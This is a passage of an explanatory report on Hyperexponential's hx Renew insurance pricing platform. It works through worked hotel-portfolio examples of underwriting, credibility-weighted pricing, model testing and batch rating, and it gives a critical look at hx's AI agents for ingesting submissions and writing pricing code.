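# Hyperexponential's AI underwriting and pricing platform for commercial insurers

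## What does pricing and underwriting a commercial risk involve?

Hyperexponential (hx) is a London software company whose main product, hx Renew, lets commercial insurers build pricing models and use them on individual risks. Guidewire makes the systems where insurers keep their policies, bills and claims. In October 2026 it agreed to buy hx for $1.7 billion in cash and up to $400 million more depending on revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Guidewire to Buy UK Insurance AI Firm hyperexponential* (2026). The companies expected to close the deal in December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Q1 2027* (2026).

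### From submission to renewal

A hypothetical hotel group wants to insure £200m of property against risks such as fire and flood. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The group hires a broker to approach insurers on its behalf. The broker lists the hotels with their addresses, construction and rebuilding costs, adds a record of past claims and a note of the cover the client wants, and sends this package, called a submission, to several insurers. The broker works for the client and so has an incentive to present the hotels favourably, but also has a duty to disclose anything material to the risk. Brokers vary in how well they fulfil that duty. *The Premium Rating of Commercial Risks* (Michaelides, Brown and colleagues, 1997), a paper by a working party of British actuaries, suggests that this variation could be one of the most significant factors in underwriting.

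The submission goes to an underwriter, who decides whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price. The first step is triage, which means checking whether the insurer wants to cover hotels, whether the broker has sent enough information to price the risk, and whether there is time before the current policy expires. Triage matters to insurers because they put work into many quotes that never become policies. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, illustrates the "close ratio", the share of quotes that become policies, with an insurer that issues 300,000 quotes and wins 60,000 policies, or 20%.

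If the hotels pass triage, the underwriter enters their details into a pricing model, or rater, which is a program or spreadsheet that turns facts about a risk into a price. An actuary built the model by working out from past claims what each pound's worth of hotel property costs the insurer in an average year, then allowing for expenses and profit. The actuary often never sees this hotel group, though a very large or unusual risk may get its own analysis. The underwriter may also send a surveyor. Much depends on what Michaelides and colleagues call "housekeeping", the care that managers take over buildings, staff and processes, which is rarely clear from a form.

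The quote sent to the broker contains a premium and a set of terms, including the deductible (the part of each loss that the client bears), the limits, the exclusions and perhaps a condition that the group fits sprinklers in an old kitchen. The broker has a rival quote and asks for a lower premium or a smaller deductible. Any change in terms changes the claims the insurer should expect, so the underwriter ought to run the model again each time. Once the client accepts, the insurer binds the policy (puts it into force) and staff record it in the core system.

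The process repeats at renewal a year later. Suppose the group has bought another hotel, so that it now insures £220m, and its premium rises from £200,000 to £210,000. The premium has gone up 5%, but the price per pound of cover has fallen from 0.100% to about 0.095%, a cut of roughly 4.5%. Insurers track this "rate change" separately because the total premium doesn't show it. Michaelides and colleagues point out that the existing insurer also has an advantage at renewal, since it often holds more claims information than it discloses to the market.

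### Why a car is easier

A car insurer has many similar policies and asks every driver the same questions, so a computer can do nearly all the pricing. Businesses differ far more in type and size. Michaelides and colleagues found that commercial insurers lacked adequate claims statistics even for whole portfolios, so underwriters had to supplement the data with judgement.

The difficulty depends on the size of the client. Pricing small shops is fairly similar to pricing cars. After testing several methods on simulated data, the working party concluded that generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique in personal insurance, should work for small shops even with fairly little data. The largest clients produce enough claims that insurers can learn something about their risk from their own records. A mid-sized hotel group has too few claims to be priced on its own record and too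 many peculiarities for a standard rate. Specialty lines, such as aviation, marine, cyber or energy, are harder still, because there may be only a handful of comparable risks anywhere and one bad event can cost more than decades of small ones.

Inconsistent documents make underwriting harder. Each broker lays out submissions differently, and the insurer that supplies a claims record may have its own way of estimating unsettled claims. In 1996 the Association of British Insurers recommended a standard form for these records. Michaelides and colleagues report that most insurers agreed in principle but continued to fill it in differently. A typical record gave the current position for each of the last three to five years but did not show how the estimates had changed. Brokers also pressed underwriters to leave out large claims, arguing that the client had fixed the cause or had been unlucky.

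The price also depends on how the cover is structured. A big client may buy its insurance in layers, with one insurer paying the first £10m of any loss and another paying the next £40m. Several firms may split each layer by percentage. Our hotel group may never have had a loss above £10m, so its own record is nearly useless for pricing the upper layer. Michaelides and colleagues also cite the experience of many insurers that large claims tend to end up costing more than first estimated. An underwriter who relies on those first estimates will charge too little for the cover above a large deductible.

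Negotiated terms also make the loss record harder to use. If the group had a £50,000 deductible in the past and now wants one of £10,000, the insurer can't look up past losses between the two figures, because the group probably never reported them.

### Two estimates and a weight

Exposure rating prices a risk from its size and type. The actuary's rate for the hotel group is 0.06% of insured value a year, so £200m of property gives an expected annual loss of £120,000. IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* traces the method to early American actuaries, who sorted workers' compensation risks into classes and priced each class at its expected cost. But the £120,000 is a figure for hotels of this sort in general, and this group might be much better or worse run than most.

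Experience rating starts from the client's own claims. It takes more than averaging the last five years. In the method that Michaelides and colleagues set out, the analyst

- projects each past year's claims to their likely final cost, since some are still open;
- adjusts each year for changes in the size of the business and in the cover, and for inflation;
- looks at the results for trends and volatility, then repeats the exercise with the largest claims capped;
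- adds back an allowance for large claims, usually drawn from the insurer's wider portfolio.

Suppose this produces £160,000 for the hotel group. The group's claims record is worse than is typical for similar businesses, and the underwriter has to decide how much weight to give that record.

Actuaries settle that with a credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much trust the client's own record deserves:

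expected loss = weight × experience estimate + (1 − weight) × exposure estimate

With a weight of 0.25, the hotel group's expected loss is 0.25 × £160,000 + 0.75 × £120,000 = £130,000. Writing about group life insurance, the actuarial consultancy Milliman (2011) describes the most widely used credibility model in the same form, a linear combination of the client's experience and everyone's.

The weight of 0.25 comes mostly from the number of claims. In Michaelides and colleagues' simulated portfolio, a class of business with 272 claims got a weight of 0.5 and one with 2,819 claims got full weight. If the weight grows with the square root of the claim count, a common textbook rule, 0.25 corresponds to about 68 claims. The same exercise exposed a flaw in the rule, which is that a class can have few claims because it is safe, and the formula then discounts the evidence of its safety. *The Complement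 of Credibility* (1998), a commentary on a paper by the actuary Boor, describes choosing the figure that gets the remaining weight as "of no less importance" than setting the weight.

A record with few claims calls for caution because it may include no large ones. Michaelides and colleagues estimated that in a typical British employers' liability account of the 1990s, about 2% of claims exceeded £100,000, and these made up between a quarter and a third of the total cost. A client with 30 claims a year could easily go a year or more without one. Similarly, five years without a large claim are weak evidence that a hotel group will not have a serious fire.

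Underwriters who price by judgement seem to make consistent errors in weighing past claims. The working party asked 22 of them to price a motor fleet over successive renewals. They gave too much weight to the value of reported claims and too little to how often claims happened, so their prices swung sharply after each year's results and tended to be too low. The test was small and covered only one type of risk, but it is directly relevant to the purpose of a pricing model, which is to state the weights so that a colleague can check them.

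### From expected loss to premium

An expected loss of £130,000 is only part of the price. Under Werner and Modlin's basic equation, premium should cover losses, the cost of handling claims, other business expenses and a target profit. They note that an insurer, unlike a seller of soup or shoes, does not know its main cost at the time of the sale.

Suppose expenses of all kinds, including the broker's commission, take 30% of the hotel group's premium and the insurer wants 5% as profit. That leaves 65% for claims, so

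technical premium = £130,000 / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = £130,000 / 0.65 = £200,000

The technical premium is the amount the model calculates the insurer needs to charge. At that premium, the loss ratio, which is claims cost divided by premium, is 65% here. The combined ratio adds expenses to the claims cost and is 95%. A combined ratio under 100% means the insurer makes an underwriting profit.

Now the broker asks for 5% off. The buildings are no less likely to burn, so the expected claims stay at £130,000. What happens to expenses depends on how much of them moves with the premium, as commission does and office rent does not. The two extremes look like this:

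| | Technical premium | 5% discount, expenses fixed in pounds | 5% discount, expenses stay at 30% of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | £200,000 | £190,000 | £190,000 |
| Expected claims | £130,000 | £130,000 | £130,000 |
| Expenses | £60,000 | £60,000 | £57,000 |
| Expected profit | £10,000 | nil | £3,000 |
| Loss ratio | 65% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Combined ratio | 95% | 100% | 98.4% |

A seemingly small discount removes between 70% and 100% of the planned profit. Michaelides and colleagues found a similar problem in the premium formula. In their example, cutting commission from 10% to 5% lowers the calculated premium from 400 to about 371 and the amount left for expenses and profit from 108 to 100, although the insurer has just as much work to do. They recommended calculating expenses and profit on the premium before commission.

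An insurer can still have reason to discount. Insurers also earn income by investing premiums until claims fall due, which allowed British liability insurers to keep going from 1986 to 1995 despite underwriting losses of 15% of premium or worse every year. Prices also move with competition. The major British insurers' commercial property business went from an underwriting loss of 28% in 1991 to a profit of 13% in 1994. The working party complained that in a soft market, when competition drives prices down, underwriters tended to lower their estimate of the cost as well, seeing it through "rose tinted spectacles", so that an underpriced risk looked like a good one. It wanted the cost estimate kept separate from the price so that a manager could at least see the £10,000 that the underwriter gave away.

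### Why the models live in spreadsheets

The hotel arithmetic fits on one Excel sheet, and insurers have had decent reasons for keeping it there. An actuary can build a model without asking for a budget, an underwriter can click on a cell to see the formula, and a deal with unusual terms needs only an extra row. The usual alternative was a program that the IT department maintained, so a new hotel rate had to wait until the department could add it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in hx, describes older pricing tools built in Excel or the programming language C#, and argues that Excel models and legacy software slow insurers' price updates.

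Problems start with data entry, because the broker's list of hotels arrives in a different layout from the one the rater uses. Someone has to retype it, and later retype the result into the policy system. If they enter a £12m hotel as £1.2m, the sheet still adds up, but the exposure estimate falls by £6,480 and the technical premium by about £7,500, which is three-quarters of the planned profit.

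Copies are a worse problem, because underwriters save a file for each client and open last year's file to do this year's renewal. Suppose the actuary has meanwhile raised the hotel rate from 0.06% to 0.066%. The current model would price the renewal at about £213,800, while the old copy would still price it at £200,000. To change a rate properly, the actuary has to find every copy in use or persuade every underwriter to throw theirs away, so a cautious actuary will change rates less often than the claims warrant.

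When each price sits in its own file, among several hundred, nobody can easily combine them. The head of property may want to know how far below technical premium the team sold last quarter, or how many insured hotels stand on the same flood plain. In 1997, Michaelides and colleagues urged insurers to compare the prices they charged with those in their rate books, to see how much judgement underwriters were using. Lloyd's says in its profile of the company, *Hyperexponential (hx)*, that hx's software lets actuaries and underwriters monitor rate changes, accumulation risk (many insured properties exposed to the same event) and projected loss ratios, among other things. Spreadsheets can provide the same information, but someone must first open and reconcile them.

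The available figures for what these problems cost come from people with something to sell. Hyperexponential's marketing page *hx for actuaries* offers to eliminate "the 70% of time lost debugging Excel", but gives no survey or definition to support the figure. If it means 70% of an actuary's working time, it is hard to believe. a16z writes that insurers put the total cost of poor pricing at more than 6% of premium, but it names no insurer and applies the percentage to a $7 trillion worldwide insurance business, of which commercial cover is only a part. For the hotel group, 6% would be £12,000, more than the whole planned profit, so even a fraction of it would matter. But a16z's figure covers poorly targeted prices and avoidable claims as well as clerical overhead, and spreadsheets cause only some of these costs. Underwriters can give last year's claims too much weight, as the 22 in the motor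 fleet test did, in any software that lets them choose the weight.

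## How do actuaries and underwriters use the Hyperexponential platform?

Hyperexponential (hx) sells hx Renew as a web-based replacement for the spreadsheet rater. Actuaries write each pricing model as a program, and underwriters use it through a screen the actuaries design. The platform stores the results in a database. hx recently began calling the part that runs the models a "calculation engine", as in its *Insurance Rating & Calculation Engine*, but its function hasn't changed. hx also sells AI agents that read submissions and help write models, though they aren't required for the ordinary workflow.

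### Building a model

Only customers and partners can take hx's hands-on course in model building, but the company publishes the outline in hx's *Partner Pathway*. Trainees turn a simple liability rater into a complete pricing tool. The work has four main parts, shown here for the hotel group from the previous section:

| Part | What it does | In the hotel model |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema | Defines the facts that the model accepts and the results that it returns | Each hotel's address, use and rebuilding value, and the group's past claims |
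| Parameter files | Hold the rates and factors that actuaries expect to change | 0.06% for hotels, 30% for expenses, 5% for profit |
| Rating algorithm | Calculates the price, in the programming language Python | The two loss estimates, the weight and the premium |
| View | Gives the underwriter a screen to work on | A list of hotels, a box for the deductible, the technical premium |

The schema needs careful thought. It can require a rebuilding value to be a number, which would stop an underwriter from typing "approx. 12m" but not from entering a £12m hotel as £1.2m. To catch that error, the actuary has to add a rule, such as a warning when the value per bedroom looks too low.

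Here is a sketch of the calculation. It is illustrative and is not hx's own code.

```python
# Parameters (the actuary would keep these in a separate file)
RATE = {"hotel": 0.0006, "office": 0.0004}  # expected claims per £1 insured
FULL_WEIGHT = 1088   # number of claims at which the client's record gets full weight
EXPENSES = 0.30
PROFIT = 0.05

def technical_premium(risk):
    exposure = sum(b["value"] * RATE[b["use"]] for b in risk["buildings"])
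    weight = min(1, (risk["claim_count"] / FULL_WEIGHT) ** 0.5)
    expected = weight * risk["experience"] + (1 - weight) * exposure
    return expected / (1 - EXPENSES - PROFIT)
```

The first line of the function multiplies each building's value by the rate for its use and adds up the results. The second turns the number of past claims into a weight, the third blends the two loss estimates, and the last allows for expenses and profit. With the hotel group's figures, the function returns the same £200,000 as the hand calculation in the previous section.

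The same Python code works for five hotels or five hundred, whereas a spreadsheet needs a row for each. But an underwriter who used to click on a cell to see its formula may not be able to read the code, so the actuary should show the intermediate figures on the screen as well as the final price.

A working model would be much longer. hx's course on Python for insurance covers simulations and "increased limit factors", which actuaries use to price layers. Suppose expected claims on the first £10m of any loss at the hotel group are £100,000 a year. A factor of 1.25 for £50m raises that to £125,000 for cover up to £50m, so the layer from £10m to £50m accounts for £25,000. Actuaries can price this layer even though the group has never had a loss that large, because the factors come from a wider set of claims. A poor choice of factor can badly misprice the upper layer.

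Actuaries don't have to rewrite all this for each model. hx's *hx Renew for actuaries* describes templates for specialty insurance and components that a team can write once and reuse. hx has also launched a template for treaty reinsurance, in which a reinsurer covers a whole class of another insurer's policies under one contract. If the hotel and office models share a flood component, an error in it will affect both models, but the actuary can correct it in one place.

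hx's course teaches trainees to customise the underwriter's screen with React, a JavaScript toolkit for building web pages. An actuary who has just learned Python might want a developer's help with this.

### Testing and releasing it

If the actuary wants to raise the hotel rate from 0.06% to 0.066%, they change one number in the sketch. Before releasing the change, they need to know that it hasn't broken anything else.

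hx offers automated regression tests, which run old cases through the edited model and compare the results with what the model gave before. An office policy should cost exactly what it did yesterday. The hotel group should go from £200,000 to about £213,800, and if it comes out at £240,000 the actuary has made a mistake somewhere. These tests catch accidental changes. They can't show whether 0.066% is a good estimate of what hotel claims will cost.

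The platform keeps test and live versions side by side, and according to hx, an actuary can move a model from one to the other in a couple of clicks. Underwriters then get the new version without anyone emailing a file. In October 2026, hx wrote on its blog, *The latest from hx*, that actuaries can review, approve and release a change on the same day. The software can make that possible, but an insurer whose pricing committee meets once a month will still have to wait for its approval.

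hx's marketing varies on how much the IT department has to do with all this. *hx Renew for actuaries* promises an end to relying on IT teams, while hx's *The pricing and underwriting platform for complex risk* has actuaries changing their tools "with appropriate IT oversight". The second is more believable for a large insurer, especially where the model exchanges data with other systems.

### Pricing a risk

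An underwriter can do the whole job on hx's own screen or reach hx from another application. hx's *Underwriting Workbench* offers both arrangements. Send, a software company, makes a workbench in which underwriters manage their submissions and quotes, and it sets out the second arrangement in Send's *HyperExponential (Hx) Integration*. For the hotel group it would go like this:

1. The underwriter asks for a quote in Send's workbench, which creates a matching policy record in hx.
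2. The underwriter follows a link to hx, which fetches the hotels, their values, the dates and the layers of cover from the workbench.
3. The underwriter checks the data, fills any gaps and runs the model.
4. hx returns the prices to the workbench.
5. The underwriter completes the quote in the workbench, and hx marks its own record as final.

An insurer can also have another system send submissions straight to hx. According to hx's *hx for underwriters*, the platform can then produce a technical premium before an underwriter opens the model.

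Three prices come back to Send's workbench. The "technical price" is the technical premium, and the "achieved price" is what the insurer charges. Send also lists a "machine price" without defining it, but this is probably the model's output before anyone adjusts it.

When the broker asks for 5% off, the underwriter can enter £190,000 as the price to charge and leave the technical premium at £200,000. This keeps cost and price separate, as the British working party wanted in 1997. Insurers can build limits on such discounts into the model. The hotel underwriter might have authority to go 5% below the technical premium and need the head of property's approval for anything more. hx can send the request by email, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and the reviewer can approve it, decline it or look into it further. These limits are only a partial control, because an underwriter may be able to lower the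 price by giving the hotels a better score for housekeeping.

The underwriter can record the reasons for a decision alongside the price. hx links these notes to the data and model results on screen at the time, so a colleague who picks up the renewal can see why the group got its discount. hx can also show how the policy would affect the rest of the portfolio. If the insurer already covers £90m of property on one flood plain and this group would add £60m, the underwriter ought to know before agreeing.

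Brokers often want alternative quotes, such as one with a £50,000 deductible and another with £10,000. Send's workbench can hold several of these options for one risk, but by default they can use different versions of the model. If the actuary releases the new hotel rate between the two quotes, the difference in price will reflect the rate change as well as the deductible. Insurers can switch on a setting that prevents this.

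Once the client accepts, the insurer binds the policy. If the group buys another hotel halfway through the year, the underwriter prices the change through much the same steps. At renewal, hx copies the expiring record and fills in last year's data, so the underwriter only has to address what has changed. Send advises insurers to turn off this import if the model's structure has changed a lot, because the old data may no longer fit.

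Insurers also need to decide which model to use at renewal. One of Send's settings locks a risk to the version used to price its first quote. The default goes by the inception date, the day cover starts, but Send gives conflicting accounts of what this means for renewals. It recommends the default because the renewal will then use the same generation of model as the original policy, but its troubleshooting notes say the setting should go by the renewal's own start date, which would bring in any newer model. For the hotel group, the choice is between £200,000 and about £213,800. A central platform gets rid of stray copies of the model, but an insurer could still price renewals on old rates because of one line in a configuration file.

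### What the insurer can learn from the records

In hx's *Underwriting Governance and Modernization*, the company says that an insurer can trace the model version, inputs, overrides, referrals and approvals behind each quote. The same records have everyday uses in managing the portfolio:

| Step | Data it leaves | A later use |
|---|---|---|
| Enter or import the hotels | Locations, values, past claims | Adding up the property on one flood plain |
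| Run the model | Inputs, model version, technical premium | Testing a new rate on real policies |
| Adjust the price | Discount, reason, name of the approver | Finding out how far below technical premium the team sells |
| Compare options | A price for each deductible and limit | Seeing which terms clients choose |
| Bind the policy or lose the quote | Final terms, or an unsuccessful quote | Calculating the share of quotes that become policies |
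| Renew | Last year's price and cover beside this year's | Measuring rate change |

hx has its own dashboards for this, and insurers can also analyse the data in reporting tools such as Power BI and Tableau. Conduit Re, a reinsurer, combines its pricing data by line of business to work out development factors, the multipliers that project unsettled claims to their likely final cost, according to Stuart Quinlan, its deputy chief executive.

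To improve the next version of a model, the actuary needs claims data as well as prices, and claims are stored in the core system. FF News, reporting on a partnership between hx and the pricing software company Akur8, describes hx's pricing data as easy to combine with other business data, including claims. Somebody still has to connect the two and match each claim to the right policy. If hotel claims are 10% higher than the model predicted over several years, the actuary has a reason to raise the rate, though one bad year would be much weaker evidence.

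This also affects how to read hx's live reports. hx's *Portfolio & Profitability Management* says that every quote and every bound policy updates measures such as the loss ratio and the combined ratio. On the day the hotel policy starts, it has no claims, so its loss ratio can only be a forecast from the model. If the insurer charges the full £200,000 and the model predicts £130,000 in claims, the dashboard will show a loss ratio of 65%. If the group's true expected claims are £150,000, the expected loss ratio is 75%, but the dashboard will show 65% until claims arrive or someone changes the model. Live reports are still useful for spotting discounts and concentrations of risk, which the insurer can know immediately.

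### Repricing a whole portfolio

Before releasing a new hotel rate, an insurer will want to know how it changes the prices of policies already on its books. Batch rating means running many stored policies through a new model at once. Dislocation analysis means looking at how far each price moves and which kinds of client are affected most. Actuaries outside hx also use the term. *Dislocation Analysis* (Zolla and Holmes, 2022), a presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, is subtitled "Segment Detection of Disrupted Rates".

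Batch rating reprices many policies at once. Customers who could write scripts were already able to do this through hx's API, which lets other programs operate the platform. hx announced a built-in version at its annual conference in July 2025 (Insurance Times, 2025, *'[This] is a massive new product area for us'*) and planned to begin with an invitation-only trial. Users group policies into portfolios, choose a new model or set of rates, and compare the results on measures such as technical premium, expected loss ratio and rate adequacy (hx, *Introducing Batch Rating*). Rate adequacy usually means the premium charged as a share of technical premium. hx reports that one customer repriced 1,000 policies in under a minute.

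In an illustrative portfolio of three policies, the actuary wants to raise the hotel rate by 10%, then take 25% off for hotels with sprinklers throughout. The model prices the city and country hotels on exposure alone because they have too few claims for their records to count.

| | Hotel group | City hotel | Country hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured value | £200m | £130m | £26m | £356m |
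| Sprinklers throughout | No | Yes | No | |
| Premium charged now | £190,000 | £120,000 | £24,000 | £334,000 |
| Technical premium, current model | £200,000 | £120,000 | £24,000 | £344,000 |
| With the higher hotel rate | £213,800 | £132,000 | £26,400 | £372,200 |
| With the sprinkler discount as well | £213,800 | £99,000 | £26,400 | £339,200 |
| Change in technical premium | +6.9% | −17.5% | +10.0% | −1.4% |
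| Charged premium as a share of new technical premium | 89% | 121% | 91% | 98% |

Each policy's technical premium changes by at least 6.9%, although the total falls by only 1.4%. The hotel group's price rises by less than the 10% increase in the rate because £40,000 of its £130,000 expected loss comes from its own claims record, which hasn't changed. The city hotel now looks overpriced, and a rival insurer that gives credit for sprinklers could win its business.

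According to hx's *Build your competitive edge*, users can chain several runs together to isolate the effect of each change, as the table does. The effect attributed to each change can depend on the order. The sprinkler discount takes £33,000 off the city hotel's technical premium because it comes after the rate rise. If it came first, it would take off £30,000. The final price is £99,000 either way, but a manager who asks how much the sprinkler discount costs could correctly be given either figure.

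Repricing also doesn't account for how clients will react. Charging all three clients the new technical premium would raise the insurer's income from £334,000 to £339,200 if they all stayed. But the hotel group's premium would rise by almost 13%, and if it left, income would fall to £125,400. The insurer needs a separate estimate of who will leave, or at least an underwriter who knows the brokers.

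The new model may also need facts that nobody collected. If the old schema had no field for sprinklers, the actuary has to go back to the submissions or assume an answer for each hotel. hx encourages insurers to capture data before they know whether they will need it. That would help here, but each extra field adds work for whoever fills it in.

Noel Sequeira, hx's chief product officer, told the 2025 conference that an insurer satisfied with a simulation could quickly feed the change back into the pricing engine. For the three hotels, the actuary would release the new rates and underwriters would see them on the next quote. The insurer would still make a commercial decision about whether to raise the hotel group's premium by the full amount.

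### Connections to other systems

A submission leaves out much of what an underwriter needs to know about a hotel. Hx's *Data integrations with hx Renew* lists outside data sources that a model can use. HazardHub and AddressCloud can supply details about an address, such as distance to water, construction type and a fire score. Moody's RMS and Touchstone provide catastrophe models, which simulate events such as earthquakes and storms and estimate the damage to insured property. Other sources cover political violence, cyber risk and the accounts of British companies. A ship's identification number can bring up as many as ten facts about the ship.

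Some of these connections come ready-made, and insurers can build others themselves. In *Develop your skills, optimize your pricing workflows and recognize your achievements*, hx says that one customer's developers built a link to CyberCube, a supplier of cyber risk models, without hx's help and were testing it. Where a source has no API, hx suggests collecting the data from web pages. That can work, but it tends to break when the owner redesigns the site.

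Connecting hx to a workbench involves more than sending a price across. Suppose the hotel group's £200,000 consists of £170,000 for property damage and £30,000 for lost income after a fire. Send requires the model to return parts that add up to the total, but if they don't, its workbench still stores the inconsistent figures. Send has an optional check that blocks a quote when the prices in the two systems differ, but it is off by default. Some background tasks can also fail inside hx without notifying the underwriter. The insurer's IT staff would have to test for problems like these, which are not unusual in linked business software.

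hx also appears in the partner listings of two companies that sell core systems. Guidewire's marketplace carries a data sheet, hx's *Transform your pricing with hx Renew*, which promises to eliminate retyping through integrations but doesn't describe a specific connection to Guidewire's software. Duck Creek's *hyperexponential* is a little more definite, saying that hx's APIs integrate with Duck Creek systems. The two listings show that hx could sell alongside rival core systems before Guidewire agreed to buy it. They don't show how many insurers run either combination, or how much work it took to set up.

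### What hx leaves to others

hx describes its platform as a layer above the policy administration system, and tells insurers that they can keep their existing core systems. So when the hotel group accepts its quote, another system has to issue the policy documents, send the bill and collect the premium. If a kitchen catches fire, claims staff handle the claim elsewhere. hx does keep a "policy" for the hotel group, but this is a pricing record. In Send's arrangement, the workbench remains the system of record.

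The insurer, not the platform, provides the view of risk. An actuary has to decide, for example, that hotels cost 0.06% of insured value a year, perhaps after analysing claims in SAS or Akur8, both of which can connect to hx. The company says in *Free your team from spreadsheet chaos* that customers keep ownership of their pricing models and business logic. Customers are also responsible for the accuracy of both.

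### What the insurer has to supply

Insurers first need people to write the models and maintain them for years. For most insurers, that means actuaries who can program or are willing to learn. hx's introductory Python course covers variables, loops, lists and dictionaries. The company says actuaries with no Python experience can create their first models within days, which is plausible for a model like the hotel sketch. A model that runs thousands of simulations over hundreds of buildings takes more skill, and hx's *Developer Pathway* lists a planned course on finding and fixing slow code.

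Underwriters need time as well, since they know which facts brokers provide and which questions they will leave blank. Even if an insurer builds an excellent model, its underwriters could still price in Excel and copy the answer into hx afterwards. hx offers a course on managing the change, based on what it describes as more than 40 transformations, with separate chapters on working with underwriters and with IT.

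An insurer moving from spreadsheets has to find the current version of each one, work out what it does and rewrite it in Python. hx now has a tool that converts Excel raters. hx recommends a parallel run, in which staff price the same risks in both the spreadsheet and the new model and compare the results. If the spreadsheet gives £200,000 for the hotel group and the new model gives £213,800, someone has to find out whether the new code is wrong or the spreadsheet has an old rate. Even if the prices match, the new model may contain mistakes copied from the spreadsheet.

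hx says that most implementations for actuarial teams take four to eight weeks, depending on the models and connections involved. A large insurer should expect a full programme to take longer. Aviva's specialty business planned to have 20 models live after nine months and met that target, according to Shyam Bhayani, its head of pricing for that business. This works out at about one model every two weeks. Conduit Re had a different starting point, because it adopted hx before it opened for business. hx says that its engineers helped the reinsurer to set up the platform, connect it to internal tools and begin building raters ahead of the launch.

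## What does AI do in the product?

Hyperexponential (hx) sells AI tools that speed up the work around the pricing calculation, such as writing the code and entering the hotels.

### Three meanings of "AI underwriting"

People use "AI" to describe very different kinds of software. A statistical model predicts losses. With enough years of data on hotel fires, it can estimate how much more it costs to insure a hotel with an old kitchen. Insurers used such models long before chatbots existed. A language model reads and writes text, so it can find rebuilding values in a broker's email or turn a description of a formula into Python. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database or a pricing model. It works through a task in steps, choosing each one based on the last result.

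hx sells language-model tools and agents. Customers supply the statistical models, either by writing them in Python or by importing results, such as the rating factors that FF News says insurers can bring in from Akur8. In *Why verticalized AI agents won't work in insurance*, Adam Ben-David, who leads hx's AI team, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that "traditional" AI accounts for 60–80% of AI's value in insurance and generative AI for the rest. If that is right, much of the value lies in models that hx leaves to its customers, though McKinsey's "traditional" category also includes automation, which hx does sell.

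Ordinary code still calculates the price. Jamie Wilson explains in *Meet hyperoperator* that hx's newest agent calls "deterministic" calculation engines, which always give the same answer for the same inputs. The language model supplies the inputs and starts the run, but it doesn't work out 0.75 × £120,000 itself. Ben-David defends this design with the FAITH benchmark, on which leading models got 10–20% of multi-step calculations from financial tables wrong. Newer models are better at arithmetic, but an insurer would still have good reason to prefer fixed code, because an actuary can inspect it and reproduce an old quote exactly. Fixed code doesn't prevent input errors, such as the language model reading a £12m hotel as £1.2m.

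### What hx has launched

hx launched its first AI tools, under the name hx AI, in March 2025. According to Jain (2025), in *hyperexponential launches suite of AI-powered capabilities*, they were a Data Ingestion Library, which moves data from documents into pricing models, and a Virtual Actuarial Assistant, which suggests code to actuaries as they work. hx seems to have renamed these the Ingestion Agent and the Actuarial Agent.

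On 15 July, hx (2025) announced that Aviva had agreed to test the Actuarial Agent for six months in a beta programme. Aviva planned to use it for jobs such as adding new information to pricing tools and improving the code of existing models. On 8 December, hx's *hx expands partnership with Aviva* (2025) reported "successful early testing" and said that Aviva had opted in to the rest of the AI products. The announcement gives no figures for the time the agent saved or the mistakes it made. Aviva's decision is still some evidence that the tools were useful, since its staff had tried two of them on their own models.

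On 8 July 2026, hx introduced its latest agent, hyperoperator, which coordinates the others. The company said then that its agents for reading submissions, developing models and assessing risks were already in use across its customer base, but did not say how many customers used each one. Chris Camps, in *hx Live London 2026*, describes a controlled rollout of hyperoperator to selected customers, and hx's *Book a Demo* invites others to request a place in a later group.

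| Feature | Announced | Input | Output | What a person decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial Agent | March 2025, under its earlier name | Instructions in English, or an Excel rater | Code for a pricing model | Whether to accept and release the code | In use |
| Ingestion Agent | March 2025, under its earlier name | The broker's documents | Completed fields in the pricing model | Whether the facts are right | In use |
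| Portfolio Intelligence | July 2025 | Stored policies and proposed rates | The effect on the whole portfolio | Whether to change rates or appetite | In use, with more features planned |
| Triage | September 2025 | Submissions and the insurer's appetite | A ranked list with rough prices | Which risks to quote | In use |
| Underwriting Agent | By December 2025 | A submission in structured form | Research and a price | The final price and terms | In use |
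| Hyperoperator | July 2026 | A broker's email | A file ready for a decision, or sometimes a quote | Whatever the insurer reserves for a person | Controlled rollout |

### Writing a pricing model

An actuary who wants to move the hotel spreadsheet into hx can give it to the Actuarial Agent and type "Build a rater based on this spreadsheet". *Top 10 prompts to try with hx's Actuarial Agent* (Ben-David, 2025) includes this prompt. The agent works inside hx's code editor and can read the code of existing models. It can produce all four parts of a model, from the data schema to the underwriter's screen, using the spreadsheet or a description in English, according to hx's *The AI-powered Copilot for Pricing Model and Rater Development*. The actuary then reads the code, corrects it and runs the usual tests before release.

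The hard part of a conversion is often working out what the spreadsheet was meant to do. For example, a row might take 10% off for a hotel with its own fire crew. The agent can translate that row into Python perfectly, but if the spreadsheet doesn't show whether the discount is a general rule or a favour to one client, the actuary has to find out.

Ben-David's other prompts cover smaller jobs. An actuary can ask the agent to explain an error, add comments to code, rearrange a screen or summarise a model for someone who isn't an actuary. The agent can also look for duplicated logic and outdated assumptions. It might flag that the 0.06% hotel rate hasn't changed since 2019, but someone has to analyse the claims to learn that the rate should now be 0.066%.

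### Do model builds really fall from weeks to minutes?

Amrit Santhirasenan, hx's chief executive, said at the March 2025 launch that builds that once took "weeks or even months" could now take minutes, as Jain reported. hx's *Build a pricing tool in minutes* repeats the claim, and hx promises "production-ready models" in that time on its Actuarial Agent page. hx doesn't say what size of model it timed, when the timing started and stopped, or whether it included testing and approval.

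The company's other figures are much lower. Ben-David puts the improvement in building and refining models at "up to 10x". If a build takes an actuary four weeks, or 150 working hours, a tenfold speedup would cut it to 15 hours, or two working days. Finishing it in 30 minutes would be 300 times faster. According to an hx job advertisement, *Senior Engineer*, work that took months now takes "weeks—or even days".

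The minutes most likely refer to writing a first draft of the code. That is easy to believe for a simple rater, because AI coding tools now routinely write programs of that length in minutes. But an insurer can't sell policies from a first draft. The course outline for consultants in hx's *Partner Pathway* has one chapter on design and validation and another on testing and user acceptance, in which underwriters try the tool before it goes live.

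The effect on the whole project depends on how much of it is coding. Here is an illustrative four-week build:

| Stage | Without AI | Agent writes the code | Agent also halves the planning and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the model should do | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Writing the code | 8 days | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
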